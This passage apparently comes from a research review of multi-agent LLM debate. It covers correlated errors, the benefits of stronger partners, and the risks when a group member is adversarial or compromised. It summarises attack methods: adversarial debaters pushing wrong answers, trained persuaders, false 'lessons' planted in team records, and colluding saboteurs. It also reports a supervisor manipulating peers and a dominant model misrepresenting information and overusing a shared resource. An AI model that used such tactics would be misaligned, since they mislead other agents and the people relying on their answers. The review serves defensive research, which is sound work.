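Two models that each get 80% of four-option questions right would agree on about 65% of them by chance. If they agree on 86%, CAPA is (0.86 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or 0.6. A CAPA of zero means the models agree no more often than independent models would. The full measure uses the probability each model gives to every option, so it also reflects how confident they are.

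Goel and colleagues found that, among 130 models, more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. They also found that a strong model learned more from a weak model's training labels when the two made different mistakes. This held after they adjusted for the difference in accuracy, although the correlation weakened from −0.85 to −0.35. The result supports the condition for debate only indirectly, because the strong model trained on the weak model's labels rather than reading its messages.

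Shared mistakes also make a stronger model a more lenient checker. In one of Goel and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as right and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though Qwen2.5-7B had scored lower on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41%, against 51% for the Llama model).

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models on a 71-model leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. More accurate models agreed on errors more often, even after the researchers accounted for shared developers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) puts the rate of agreement on wrong answers at 87% for legal questions. When both models make the same mistake, the partner's reply gives the receiver a reason to keep it.

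GitHub's remedy is a reviewer from another model family. Newer evidence suggests that this helps less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the share of cases in which both models are wrong as

both wrong = *p*₁*p*₂ + *r* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the models' error rates and *r* is the correlation between their errors. They tested 15 open models on true and false claims, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

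The formula explains why. In the example with 10% and 5% error rates, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the questions that both models miss from about 2.9 to 2.2 in 100. The partner could then help with 7.8 of the receiver's 10 errors instead of 7.1. Choosing a partner from a different model family therefore helps, but choosing one with a lower error rate may well help more.

Adding more partners doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so their nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391)). Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

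Debate doesn't remove shared errors either. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested 15 open models on rough estimates of unknown quantities. Three rounds of debate between copies of the same model cut the spread of answers within a group by 93%, but left the error common to all copies almost unchanged. Different models also tended to miss the same questions in the same direction. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced error by 6.6% compared with groups made up of copies of just one of them, but no mixture beat the most accurate model.

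Recent models still fail on some of the same problems. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, all got the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems wrong, so no method of choosing among their answers could have scored above 94.8%. On a set of hard science questions, at least one model always chose the right option when options were given, but all of them failed on 10 of 79 questions when they had to write their own answers. Multiple-choice tests can therefore make a group of models seem less prone to shared mistakes than it is.

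### Asking the stronger model instead

A developer who can put a stronger model in a group can usually just ask that model the question. Nilayam and colleagues compared the group with its stronger partner in five settings, counting the group as right when at least two of its three members were. The group in its best round was never more accurate than the partner in its own best round of the same debate.

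That comparison slightly overstates the partner's ability, because the partner was also reading the others' answers. In three of the five settings, the mixed group beat the best result of the partner's uniform group. Two of these settings combined GPT-4.1 and Gemini-Flash and reached 82.5% and 82.7%, compared with 81.6% for a uniform group of Gemini-Flash, the better of the two models. Mixing may have added about a percentage point, though the researchers picked each group's best round afterwards.

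In the nine combinations with a stronger partner, including the three extra tests with Qwen-7B, debate used between 40.6 and 86.7 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that models process) as asking the partner once. A debate makes 15 calls to the models, and the later ones include the other members' full replies. Even so, the group's best round beat the partner's first answer in only three of the nine combinations. Token counts aren't prices, and the weaker model's tokens may be much cheaper, but the saving would have to be very large to offset this many extra tokens.

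Simpler combinations have the same problem. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, took the most common of a model's 16 answers to each of 150 competition problems. They replaced it only when at least five of a helper model's eight answers agreed on a different one, and also tried stricter thresholds. Stronger helpers improved the weakest model's accuracy at some thresholds. But a plain vote among the helper's eight answers was always more accurate than the combination, so including the weaker model's 16 answers used extra computation and made the result worse.

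In the same experiment, some corrections needed no stronger model. The models wrote programs to solve the problems, and the researchers ran them. Replacing an answer only when at least six of eight programs agreed on a new one fixed 2.6 answers per 100 and made no correct answer wrong.

A stronger partner is more economical in long tasks, where it can help at a few difficult points and leave the rest to a cheaper model. *Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026) paired Gemini 3 Flash with the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro as adviser. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, Flash alone solved 18% and Pro alone solved 62%. With a small program trained to decide when Flash should ask for advice, the pair solved 48% at about half of Pro's cost. Across the paper's three sets of tasks, the pair closed 44% to 81% of the gap between the two models.

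The timing of the advice mattered a great deal. Flash solved only 28% of the software problems when it received a similar amount of advice at random moments, and 34% when it asked at every opportunity, up to a limit of four requests. When the system chose when to ask, it asked less than once every two tasks, usually late, and solved 29%.

Some of the adviser's ability still did not reach Flash. Of the software tasks that the pair failed with well-timed advice, 58% failed mainly because Flash did not act on relevant advice it had received.

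## Can an honest stronger partner protect a group that already contains an adversary?

An honest partner has a harder job when another member of the group deliberately argues for a wrong answer. In an early study of this problem, *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024) put one adversary into three-member debates about general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and law. They gave the adversary a wrong answer, told it to win the others over and reminded it every round to keep its position. The final majority vote was between 10 and almost 40 percentage points less accurate than in debates without an adversary. The experiment measured only whether answers were correct.

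Part of that loss needs no persuasion. The adversary votes too, so a correct majority requires both honest members to be right. Suppose each honest member is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. Three of them would reach a correct majority on 78% of questions, but two of them and an adversary would do so on only 49%. (Copies of one model share many mistakes, so the real loss from the vote alone is smaller.)

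The change between the first round and the last is a better sign of persuasion, because the adversary's vote counts in both. Groups of GPT-3.5 lost 20 to 30 points over the debate, and their honest members increasingly agreed with the adversary. Groups of GPT-4o changed by between −6 and +9 points, even though their adversary was also GPT-4o. Honest members that adopted the wrong answer tended to keep it, even in debates of nine rounds. A warning that one member might be an adversary helped some models but not others.

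*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, also from 2024, describes an "inspector" added to the group to review and correct the other members' messages. Together with a procedure that let members challenge each other, the inspector recovered up to 96.4% of the errors that faulty members had introduced. But an inspector is assigned to find errors, while a partner in a debate answers the same question as everyone else.

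### Swapping in a stronger member

Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, tested whether an ordinary debate partner can help. They published this study in June 2026, five months before *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk*. It compares three groups, each with three members:

- The clean group has three honest copies of one model.
- The attacked uniform group has two honest copies and a third that the researchers instructed to defend a wrong answer.
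- The attacked mixed group keeps that adversary and one honest copy, but an honest GPT-OSS-120B replaces the other honest copy.

The original model was Llama-3.1-70B or GPT-4.1. Both worked on MATH-hard, and GPT-4.1 also worked on 682 problems from SciBench, a test of scientific reasoning. Each debate had four rounds of revision, and the researchers ran each experiment three times.

They used two main measures, both of which leave out the adversary's own answers:

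harmful-revision rate = changes that end in a wrong answer / all changes of answer

flip rate = questions on which at least one honest member ends wrong / questions that every honest member first answered correctly

The harmful-revision rate covers the first exchange only, while the flip rate compares the first answers with the last.

The harmful-revision rate can miss serious damage. A change from one wrong answer to another counts as harmful, so a model that often starts wrong can score badly without any adversary. In the clean Llama group, 89.1% of changes ended in a wrong answer. In the attacked uniform group the rate was 87.2%, which looks like a slight improvement. But the honest members were changing their answers much more often. Multiplying the rate by the number of changes makes the damage visible:

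| Llama on MATH-hard, per 100 answers from honest members | Answers changed | Changed to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Clean group | 21.8 | 19.4 |
| Attacked uniform group | 38.5 | 33.6 |
| Attacked mixed group | 29.1 | 12.7 |

The flip rate doesn't have this problem, because it starts from questions that the honest members had right. These are the results, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Original model and test | Clean group | Attacked uniform group | Attacked mixed group |
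|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, MATH-hard | 13.6% (10.4–17.6) | 30.8% (26.1–35.9) | 6.1% (4.0–9.3) |
| GPT-4.1, MATH-hard | 8.7% (6.7–11.4) | 9.1% (7.0–11.8) | 5.4% (3.8–7.6) |
| GPT-4.1, SciBench | 0.4% (0.2–0.9) | 7.3% (6.0–8.8) | 2.6% (1.9–3.7) |

With Llama, the adversary more than doubled the flip rate, and swapping in GPT-OSS then cut it to a fifth of that level. On SciBench, the adversary raised GPT-4.1's flip rate from almost zero to 7.3%, and the swap removed about two thirds of that increase.

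On MATH-hard the adversary hardly affected GPT-4.1, so GPT-OSS had little damage to prevent. Honest members finished with 1,173 right answers whether or not the group contained an adversary. In 78 cases a member's final answer was right in the clean group and wrong in the attacked one, and in another 78 the reverse happened. Nilayam and colleagues think that the adversary led some debates to settle on its wrong answer but kept members of others from changing a right answer to a wrong one. Some of these differences may be variation between runs, which could have been measured by comparing two clean groups.

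### Did GPT-OSS protect the weaker model or only replace it?

GPT-OSS is one of the two honest members whose answers count towards the flip rate in the attacked mixed group. If it rarely abandons a right answer, the flip rate can fall even when the Llama or GPT-4.1 beside it doesn't benefit. The researchers call the swap a defence of the remaining honest members, but they don't report the original member's answers separately. Their figures still rule out some possibilities.

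An honest Llama lost fewer right answers when its honest partner was GPT-OSS than when it was another Llama. In the attacked mixed group, Llama, GPT-OSS or both lost a right answer on 6.1% of the questions, so Llama lost at most 6.1%. In the attacked uniform group, at least one of the two honest Llamas lost its right answer on 30.8% of the questions. Each therefore lost at least 15.4% on average, and more if both ever lost the right answer on the same question.

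The two groups' flip rates are also measured on slightly different questions. When GPT-OSS joins, a question counts only if GPT-OSS got it right at first, which probably removes some of the harder ones. This difference can't explain the result for Llama either. *Borrowed Strength*, by Nilayam and colleagues, reports that Llama was right and GPT-OSS wrong in only 2.0% of cases, or about 5% of Llama's right answers. Even if the attacked uniform group had flipped on all of those, each honest Llama would still have lost nearly 14% of its other right answers.

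Accuracy after the first exchange also suggests that the stronger partner helped Llama. The two honest members of the attacked mixed group averaged 76.3% right, so Llama must have scored at least 52.6%, even if GPT-OSS made no mistakes. Honest Llamas in the attacked uniform group averaged 40.6%. Since GPT-OSS normally gets about 80% of these problems right, the honest Llama in the mixed group probably scored above 70%, roughly what Llamas scored alongside an honest GPT-OSS with no adversary. The stronger partner seems to have corrected many of Llama's mistakes as well as helping it keep its right answers.

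The same reasoning gives much weaker results for GPT-4.1:

| Original model and test | Average loss per honest copy in the attacked uniform group | Loss for the remaining copy in the attacked mixed group |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, MATH-hard | at least 15.4% | at most 6.1% |
| GPT-4.1, MATH-hard | at least 4.55% | at most 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1, SciBench | at least 3.65% | at most 2.6% |

On MATH-hard, GPT-4.1 may not have benefited, because the change in which models are counted could explain the whole fall in the flip rate. The change in questions also matters more here, since GPT-4.1 was the only model that was right in 6.3% of cases, about a twelfth of its right answers. On SciBench, the figures suggest some protection, but the margin is only about one point, and sampling error could explain it.

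The printed intervals are probably too narrow as well, because they count three runs of the same question as independent evidence, although a model often repeats its answer from one run to the next. When *Borrowed Strength* allowed for this, its intervals for reception all became wider.

The Llama figures also don't show that a group with an adversary and GPT-OSS is safer than a clean one, because they cover different numbers of honest members. The clean group's 13.6% covers three, any of which can cause a flip, while the attacked mixed group's 6.1% covers two. The average loss per Llama in the clean group could have been as low as 4.5%.

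### Does the honest partner have to be stronger?

GPT-OSS was 36 points more accurate than Llama on MATH-hard, but only 4.3 points more accurate than GPT-4.1. The only convincing result therefore comes from the pair with a wide capability gap. That fits the idea that a partner's strength protects the weaker model, but one pair can't establish it. GPT-OSS also comes from a different developer than Llama, so it may have helped because it makes different mistakes. Giving Llama an honest newcomer from another family that was no better at mathematics would have separated the two explanations.

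Nilayam and colleagues came closer to this in *Borrowed Strength*, where they added a weaker newcomer and reported the original member's results separately. An honest Gemma-3-12B debated MuSiQue questions with an adversarial Gemma and an honest Qwen-7B. After one exchange, Qwen's presence had raised the honest Gemma's accuracy by 5.0 points (interval 1.0 to 9.2), but by the last round the estimated effect was −3.0 points (interval −8.4 to +2.5). This was a single run on 300 questions, but it suggests that even a weaker honest partner can help at first, and that an early gain may not last. The accuracy figures for Llama beside GPT-OSS come from the first exchange, so they don't show how much of the correction lasted, though the flip rate covers the full debate.

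An honest partner of equal ability can also help, especially if it speaks first. Wiesmeier, Busch and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness of LLM-based multi-agent systems for engineering problems*, had a GPT-4o mini "leader" calculate the pressure loss in a water pipe. Its advisers ran on the same model. A misleading adviser insisted on a false friction formula, which gives 0.125 pascals instead of the correct 0.32. With only that adviser, the leader rejected the false answer in 47% of runs. When an honest adviser spoke before the misleading one, the leader was never misled. In the opposite order it was misled in 30% of runs. (One comparison in the paper gives 46.7% for that order, which would make the difference larger.)

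The leader's instructions warned it about misleading advice. Without that warning, and with only the misleading adviser, it accepted the false formula every time. Replacing the leader with GPT-4o or o3-mini prevented it from adopting the false answer as well as putting an honest adviser first did. Neither model adopted the false answer in any run, but GPT-4o still got the right answer only 62% of the time.

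Speaking order can't explain the Llama result, because all members of those debates answer at the same time. Answering simultaneously may, however, have limited the adversary. Zhang, Kan and colleagues (2025), in *When Allies Turn Foes*, compared three ways of exchanging messages and found that groups resisted adversaries best when members replied simultaneously and worst when they spoke in turn from the start. A strong partner might therefore find it harder to counter an adversary in a product where models work one after another.

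How persuasively an honest partner argues may matter too. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) found that attacks succeeded much less often when honest members were more persuasive, including in groups of GPT-OSS-120B. The safest groups combined persuasiveness with stubbornness. But a stubborn weaker model that needs correcting may also reject the honest partner's right answers.

### Adversaries that are more capable, adapt or work together

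The adversary in the contamination experiments was always a copy of the original model. In the Llama groups, GPT-OSS was therefore far better at mathematics than the adversary, and the experiments don't show whether it would have helped as much against an adversary of its own ability. The study also tested GPT-OSS as the adversary, but only in groups where every honest member was a copy of the original model.

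The adversary also followed a simple script and didn't adapt to replies. To test whether better arguments would do more harm, Nilayam and colleagues varied the adversary's message to GPT-4.1 on 100 MATH-hard problems. The flip rate was 7.5% for a bare wrong answer, 5.4% for a confident assertion, 5.8% for a short rationale and 10.0% for an elaborate false derivation. They conclude that having a member committed to a wrong answer matters more than how well that member argues. But the adversary had almost no effect in this setting, where the flip rate was 8.7% even in the clean group. Llama would have been a better test subject because it lost many more answers to the adversary.

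Training can make an adversary more effective. In *Persuasion from Within*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained one to exploit how honest members respond, and it cut the accuracy of a three-member honest majority on MMLU-Pro from 69% to 25%. Training the honest members on examples of the attack largely removed the effect, without a stronger partner.

An adversary can also plant a wrong answer in the team's records instead of arguing for it openly. In examples from *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026), honest agents refuted a wrong answer when a teammate proposed it directly, but accepted it when it appeared in the records as a lesson from earlier successful work, even though they had worked out the right answer themselves. A stronger partner that trusted the same records might make the same mistake.

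The number of adversaries also matters. Zhang and colleagues found that groups with a second adversary were clearly less resistant and their honest members started being misled sooner, while additional honest members generally made groups more resistant. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) observed in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* that teams of equals can dilute a lone saboteur's input. Colluding adversaries are harder to outvote, and in tests by Liu and colleagues they could change the final answer while persuading very few honest members. In a three-member group like those with GPT-OSS, a second adversary would leave only one honest member, either the weaker model or its protector.

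## What happens when the stronger partner is the one compromised?

An honest GPT-OSS-120B helped Llama keep its right answers while another member of the group argued for wrong ones. If an attacker takes over GPT-OSS, Llama loses that help and has a new adversary to resist. A group's most useful member can therefore also do the most damage if compromised. The debate experiments on this measure correct answers, not harmful behaviour.

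In *Borrowed Strength*, Nilayam and colleagues ran each mixed group twice, once with an honest partner and once with the same model in an adversarial role. After four rounds, Qwen-7B was 21.37 points better off with an honest GPT-OSS than in its uniform group, but 6.23 points worse off with an adversarial one. More than three quarters of this 27.60-point difference is the loss of the honest partner's help.

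Gemma-3-12B, a less accurate partner than GPT-OSS, helped Qwen by 11.05 points, which was less than GPT-OSS did. When Gemma was made adversarial, Qwen lost 18.96 points and ended up 7.91 points below its uniform group. The weaker adversary therefore left Qwen at least as badly off as GPT-OSS, which left it 6.23 points below, although the difference may be due to chance. Qwen's total loss was larger with GPT-OSS because GPT-OSS had been helping it more.

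GPT-OSS also followed the adversarial instructions more consistently than Gemma, keeping to its role throughout 99.75% of debates, compared with 68.54% for Gemma. When only debates in which the adversary gave a wrong answer in every round were counted, the total loss rose to 24.72 points with Gemma and 27.93 with GPT-OSS, and most of the difference between them disappeared. The remaining difference can't be attributed to capability alone, because the two models also argue in different styles.

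### Does a more capable partner do more harm?

Across the nine combinations of receiver and partner, the answer at first seems to be a clear yes. After one exchange with a stronger adversarial partner, receivers lost an average of 10.16 percentage points more of their right answers than they did in a uniform group. With a weaker adversarial partner the extra corruption averaged only 0.36 points. But the six results behind the larger average are very uneven:

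| Receiver | Stronger partner | Gap (points) | Right answers lost, uniform group | Right answers lost, compromised partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Gemini-Flash | 3.5 | 8.8% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | GPT-OSS-120B | 4.3 | 8.8% | 9.9% |
| Llama-8B | Qwen-7B | 4.8 | 0.7% | 25.2% |
| Qwen-72B | GPT-OSS-120B | 14.7 | 1.5% | 2.3% |
| Llama-1B | Gemma-2B | 23.3 | 18.4% | 29.4% |
| Llama-70B | GPT-OSS-120B | 36.0 | 8.8% | 30.9% |

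The three Llama receivers account for nearly all of the average, with about 25, 11 and 22 points of extra corruption. The other three changed by about one point each. Qwen-72B lost few of its right answers with a partner almost 15 points more accurate, while Llama-8B lost a quarter of its right answers with a partner less than 5 points more accurate. Without Llama-1B, whose test was small, the correlation between the accuracy gap and extra corruption is 0.61, and chance could explain it (p = 0.09).

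How readily a receiver learned from an honest partner didn't predict how easily an adversarial one misled it. GPT-4.1 readily adopted its partners' right answers but gave up few of its own under attack. Llama-1B seldom learned from its honest partner, yet gave up 29% of its own right answers to the adversarial one. A developer therefore can't estimate this risk by measuring how readily the weaker model learns from an honest partner.

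It isn't obvious why a stronger model would be a better adversary in this experiment, since the researchers gave every adversary both the correct answer and a plausible wrong answer to defend. Even a weak model didn't have to solve the problem to know what to argue against. A stronger model might still write more convincing false reasoning or follow its instructions more closely. Also, when the gap in ability between the two models is wide, the receiver is often weak at the task and may be easier for any partner to mislead.

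Comparing different adversaries against the same receiver avoids that last problem. In a June 2026 study by Nilayam and colleagues, honest copies of Llama-70B got 40.6% right after one exchange with an adversarial Llama and 34.2% after one with an adversarial GPT-OSS, compared with about 42% when nobody was adversarial. That suggests the stronger adversary did more damage. However, the Llama copy isn't on the study's list of adversaries that reliably gave a wrong answer at the start. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell by less than a percentage point with either adversary.

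A weaker adversary can still do harm over several rounds. On the MuSiQue questions, an adversarial Qwen-7B had no clear effect on the stronger Gemma models after one exchange, but by the fourth round it had lowered their scores by 4.50 points (interval 0.3 to 8.8). An adversarial copy of Gemma lowered them by 9.50 points (interval 4.9 to 14.4). A developer who chooses a partner no stronger than the receiver has less help to lose if that partner is compromised, but the partner can still make the receiver worse.

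### Is the partner worth the risk?

A developer usually has to choose a partner without knowing whether somebody will compromise it. In the June study, Nilayam and colleagues suggest a way to weigh the benefit against the risk. They compared three groups, each containing two honest copies of Llama-3.1-70B whose answers they followed on MATH-hard. The third member was another honest Llama, an honest GPT-OSS or an adversarial GPT-OSS. Their main measure was again the harmful-revision rate:

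- In the uniform group, 89.1% of changes were harmful.
- With an honest GPT-OSS, 35.2% were.
- With an adversarial GPT-OSS, 90.0% were.

The honest partner's *bonus* is the improvement over the uniform group, 89.1 − 35.2 = 53.9 points. The adversarial partner's *penalty* is the deterioration, 90.0 − 89.1 = 0.9 points. Together they make up the *replacement cost*, which is what a developer loses when an honest partner becomes an adversarial one:

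replacement cost = bonus + penalty = 53.9 + 0.9 = 54.8 points

Let *q* be the probability that the partner is compromised. Adding the partner brings the bonus with probability 1 − *q* and the penalty with probability *q*. It is worth adding, on average, as long as (1 − *q*) × bonus is larger than *q* × penalty, which rearranges to

*q* < bonus / (bonus + penalty)

For Llama that is 53.9 / 54.8, or about 98%. Taken literally, this means a developer should add even a partner that is almost certainly compromised, because there is hardly any penalty.

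But the result is different for the group's answers. By the last round, the Llamas got about 42% right in the uniform group, 71% with the honest partner and 22% with the adversarial one. Nilayam and colleagues don't calculate a break-even probability from these accuracies, but the same formula applies. The bonus is 29 points (71 − 42) and the penalty is 20 points (42 − 22), so the break-even probability is 29 / 49, or about 59%.

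The two figures differ so much partly because the harmful-revision rate hides how many more answers the Llamas changed under attack, as it did in the test of GPT-OSS as a protector. Harmful changes rose from 11.0 per 100 answers in the uniform group to 39.8 with the adversarial partner. (The uniform figure is lower than in that earlier test because the two analyses select cases differently.)

The rate also had almost no room to rise. Even if the adversary had made every change harmful, the penalty would have been only 10.9 points, and the break-even probability would still have been 53.9 / 64.8, or 83%, the lowest possible by this measure.

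The adversary continued to do damage after the first exchange, but the harmful-revision rate covers only that exchange. Llama's accuracy with the adversarial partner was 34.2% after one exchange, 24.4% after two and about 22% by the end. The break-even probability is about 78% using accuracy after one exchange, and 59% when the later rounds are included.

The other two groups in the study show that the choice of measure doesn't always shift the answer in the same direction:

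| Receiver and partner | Final accuracy: uniform, honest, compromised | Break-even from harmful revision | Break-even from final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B with GPT-OSS-120B, MATH-hard | 41.8%, 71.1%, 21.8% | 98% | 59% |
| GPT-4.1 with GPT-OSS-120B, MATH-hard | 74.8%, 81.4%, 74.5% | 88% | 96% |
| Llama-1B with Gemma-2B, GSM8K | 40.1%, 43.7%, 33.2% | 77% | 34% |

GPT-4.1 has a high break-even probability on both measures because the adversary hardly affected it. The exact value is sensitive to the groups' slightly different starting accuracies, and adjusting for them lowers it from 96% to about 87%. The results for the small models are more worrying. Gemma-2B raised Llama-1B's score by less than 4 points when honest and lowered it by about 7 when adversarial, so adding the partner was worthwhile only if the chance of compromise was below about a third.

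For most developers, the chance that a partner is compromised is surely far below any of these figures. At 10%, the Llamas could expect to get about 66% right (0.9 × 71.1 + 0.1 × 21.8), still much better than 42%. Nilayam and colleagues note that the threshold is lower for anyone who minds new errors more than missed corrections. If losing a point of accuracy is twice as bad as gaining one is good, the Llamas' threshold falls from 59% to about 42%.

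### When is it safe to defer completely?

In these debates the receiver could still reject what its partner said. A developer might instead instruct the weaker model to always adopt the stronger one's answer. If a compromised partner is always wrong, the risk is then easy to calculate.

Let *a* be the receiver's own accuracy and *s* the partner's accuracy when it is honest. A receiver that always defers is right only when its partner is both honest and correct, so its expected accuracy is (1 − *q*) × *s*. Deferring beats answering alone when that product is larger than *a*, which means

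*q* < 1 − *a* / *s*

Qwen-7B got 58.7% right on MATH-hard and GPT-OSS got 80.2%. If the chance that GPT-OSS is compromised is higher than 1 − 58.7 / 80.2, or about 27%, Qwen would do better by ignoring it.

The threshold falls quickly as the receiver's accuracy approaches its partner's. Llama-70B, at 44.2% accuracy, could benefit from deferring to GPT-OSS if the chance of compromise is below 45%. For GPT-4.1, at 75.9%, the limit is only about 5%, because deferring can raise its accuracy only slightly but can also eliminate nearly all of it.

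Qwen's actual behaviour was much safer than complete deference. In debate it gained 21.37 points from an honest GPT-OSS, about as much as it would have gained by copying every answer, but lost only 6.23 points to an adversarial one. Those figures give a break-even probability of 21.37 / 27.60, or 77%, compared with 27% for complete deference. Qwen could tell many good solutions from bad ones, even though it couldn't have produced the good ones itself. This protection probably depends on the subject, because a model can often spot a wrong step in a mathematical argument even when it couldn't have found the right one, but usually can't spot a false claim about a source it can't open.

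The calculation also assumes that the receiver has both accuracies and the probability of compromise, that it can't detect deliberately wrong answers, and that all mistakes are equally harmful. Most importantly, it assumes that a compromised partner is always wrong. A careful attacker would have no reason to make it wrong every time. Suppose the attacker leaves GPT-OSS alone on nine questions in ten and makes it wrong on the tenth. Its accuracy would be about 72%, still well above Qwen's 58.7%. To maximize its average score, the receiver should then always defer, even if its partner were certain to be compromised. The attacker would control the answer to every question it chose, and if it chose those where errors do the most damage, the average score would reflect little of the harm.

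### Influence that comes from position

A compromised model doesn't need to be stronger than the others to influence them if it controls what they read. In *MAEBE* (2025), Erisken, Gothard and colleagues tested this with six models of broadly similar ability, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama-3.1-8B. The models rated how much they agreed with 90 moral statements, such as whether it is a duty to share food equally with a stranger in a survival situation. They couldn't see each other's answers. A supervisor, a copy of GPT-4o-mini or Qwen2.5-7B, spoke to them one at a time, summarised what the others had said and tried to get them to agree.

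In another version, the researchers told the supervisor to let each model answer once and then persuade it to change that answer. The supervisor succeeded if all the models ended up agreeing on something very different from their first answers. It was still supposed to pass on truthful summaries.

A separate model classified the reasons that the six models gave for their answers. The share that cited pressure from peers rose from 28.5% with the ordinary supervisor to 43.9% with the misaligned one. The share classified as flattery or deference towards the supervisor stayed at 0.3%. Erisken and colleagues suggest that the misaligned supervisor worked indirectly, by making the models rely more on the group's apparent consensus.

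That explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't separate the group's influence from the supervisor's. The models received their peers' views only through the supervisor, whose instructions to produce agreement gave it a reason to emphasise those views. A model's stated reasons may also differ from what changed its answer. Moral statements have no answer key, so the result doesn't measure accuracy, and it doesn't cover harmful actions either. It does suggest that a receiver may attribute to its peers an influence that came from whoever reported their views.

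A model's position in a group can also change how it behaves, even without any instruction to mislead. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), groups of models drew on a shared resource that would run out if they took too much. Giving one model a dominant role made the resource much less likely to survive. In that role, GPT-4o took amounts closest to what people take, while smaller models took three to four times more. When the dominant model could also misrepresent information, the share it took rose by another 13.5 percentage points on average. A weaker model in charge may therefore be more dangerous to the others than a stronger one.

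### Stronger counterparts with interests of their own

A stronger model can also put a weaker one at a disadvantage because it is working for someone else. Bargaining is the clearest example, since both sides follow legitimate instructions and any improvement in price for one side comes at the other's expense.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let Claude models buy and sell their belongings for them. The company ran the same market four times, twice with the larger Opus 4.5 representing everyone and twice with each person having a 50% chance of getting the smaller Haiku 4.5 instead. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. These differences were substantial, since the median price was $12. One broken bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the owner and $38 when Haiku did.

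Nobody had told Opus to exploit weaker models, and instructions to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to the prices. The people with the weaker model mostly didn't notice their losses. Participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a difference that chance could easily produce. The participants were colleagues trading inexpensive things in a friendly market, so the losses and people's awareness of them could be very different elsewhere.

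Older models show a similar pattern with larger sums. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had models negotiate over electronics, vehicles and property. They compared deals between two copies of DeepSeek-R1 with deals in which GPT-3.5 or a small Qwen model replaced one of them. Weak sellers took in 7% to 14% less, and weak buyers paid 1% to about 2% more. These are percentages of the total price, and the average sale was above $1.4 million, so expensive property probably dominates the result.

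Some weak buyers paid more than the advertised price. Often, the seller had simply asked for their budget, and they revealed it despite instructions not to unless necessary. The seller then aimed for that figure.

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations in which a buyer and a seller agreed on a quantity of goods and a payment. GPT-5.2 did better than the smaller GPT-5-mini in both roles. GPT-5-mini kept 35.2% of the joint profit when buying from GPT-5.2, while GPT-5.2 kept 52.3% when buying from GPT-5-mini. GPT-5.2 got better terms as a seller partly by holding out longer. These mixed pairs created about as much total value as pairs of equal models, so the stronger model's advantage came mostly from taking a larger share.

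Between the leading models of different companies, the outcome depended more on how each model bargained. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max was highly capable but kept only 27.3% of the profit when it sold to models from Google and OpenAI. Google's Gemini-3-Pro kept 47.9% in the same role, apparently because it opened with much more demanding offers. A developer who picks the model with the higher test scores could therefore still get the smaller share of the profit.

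The weakest models also lost money when they weren't facing a stronger opponent. When Liang and Xu paired each model with a copy of itself, the lowest tier accepted contracts with an expected loss for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle tier and none for the top tier. Most of these contracts came from GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, the only two models in the study without extended reasoning. The prompts told every model to refuse such contracts. Liang and Xu recommend an automatic profit check before a weaker model accepts a deal, which would stop these losses without relying on another model's advice.

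## Can weaker partners pull a stronger model down?

A partner that hasn't been compromised can still mislead a stronger model by making ordinary mistakes. Nilayam and colleagues tracked the stronger member of four mixed groups and found that its accuracy fell in three of them. In a group with two copies of Llama-70B, GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on MATH-hard fell from 80.4% to 77.3%, while in a group made up only of copies of itself it stayed at about 81%. The Llama models gained far more accuracy than GPT-OSS lost.

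A pairing of much smaller models did worse. Gemma-2B fell from 61% to 49% when it debated two copies of Llama-1B, which started and finished at 41.5%. The test was small, and the researchers didn't measure how Gemma's score changes when it debates copies of itself.

Wynn and colleagues argue that weaker partners are a more general problem. Their study, like the others on this question, scored answers and didn't measure harmful behaviour.

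### Debate compared with a vote

Wynn and colleagues formed groups of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Each group debated for two rounds on samples of 100 questions, with five random seeds. The researchers then compared the group's majority vote after the debate with a vote on the members' first answers. Besides MMLU and GSM8K they used CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. These are most of the results, in percentages before and after debate:

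| Group | CommonSenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
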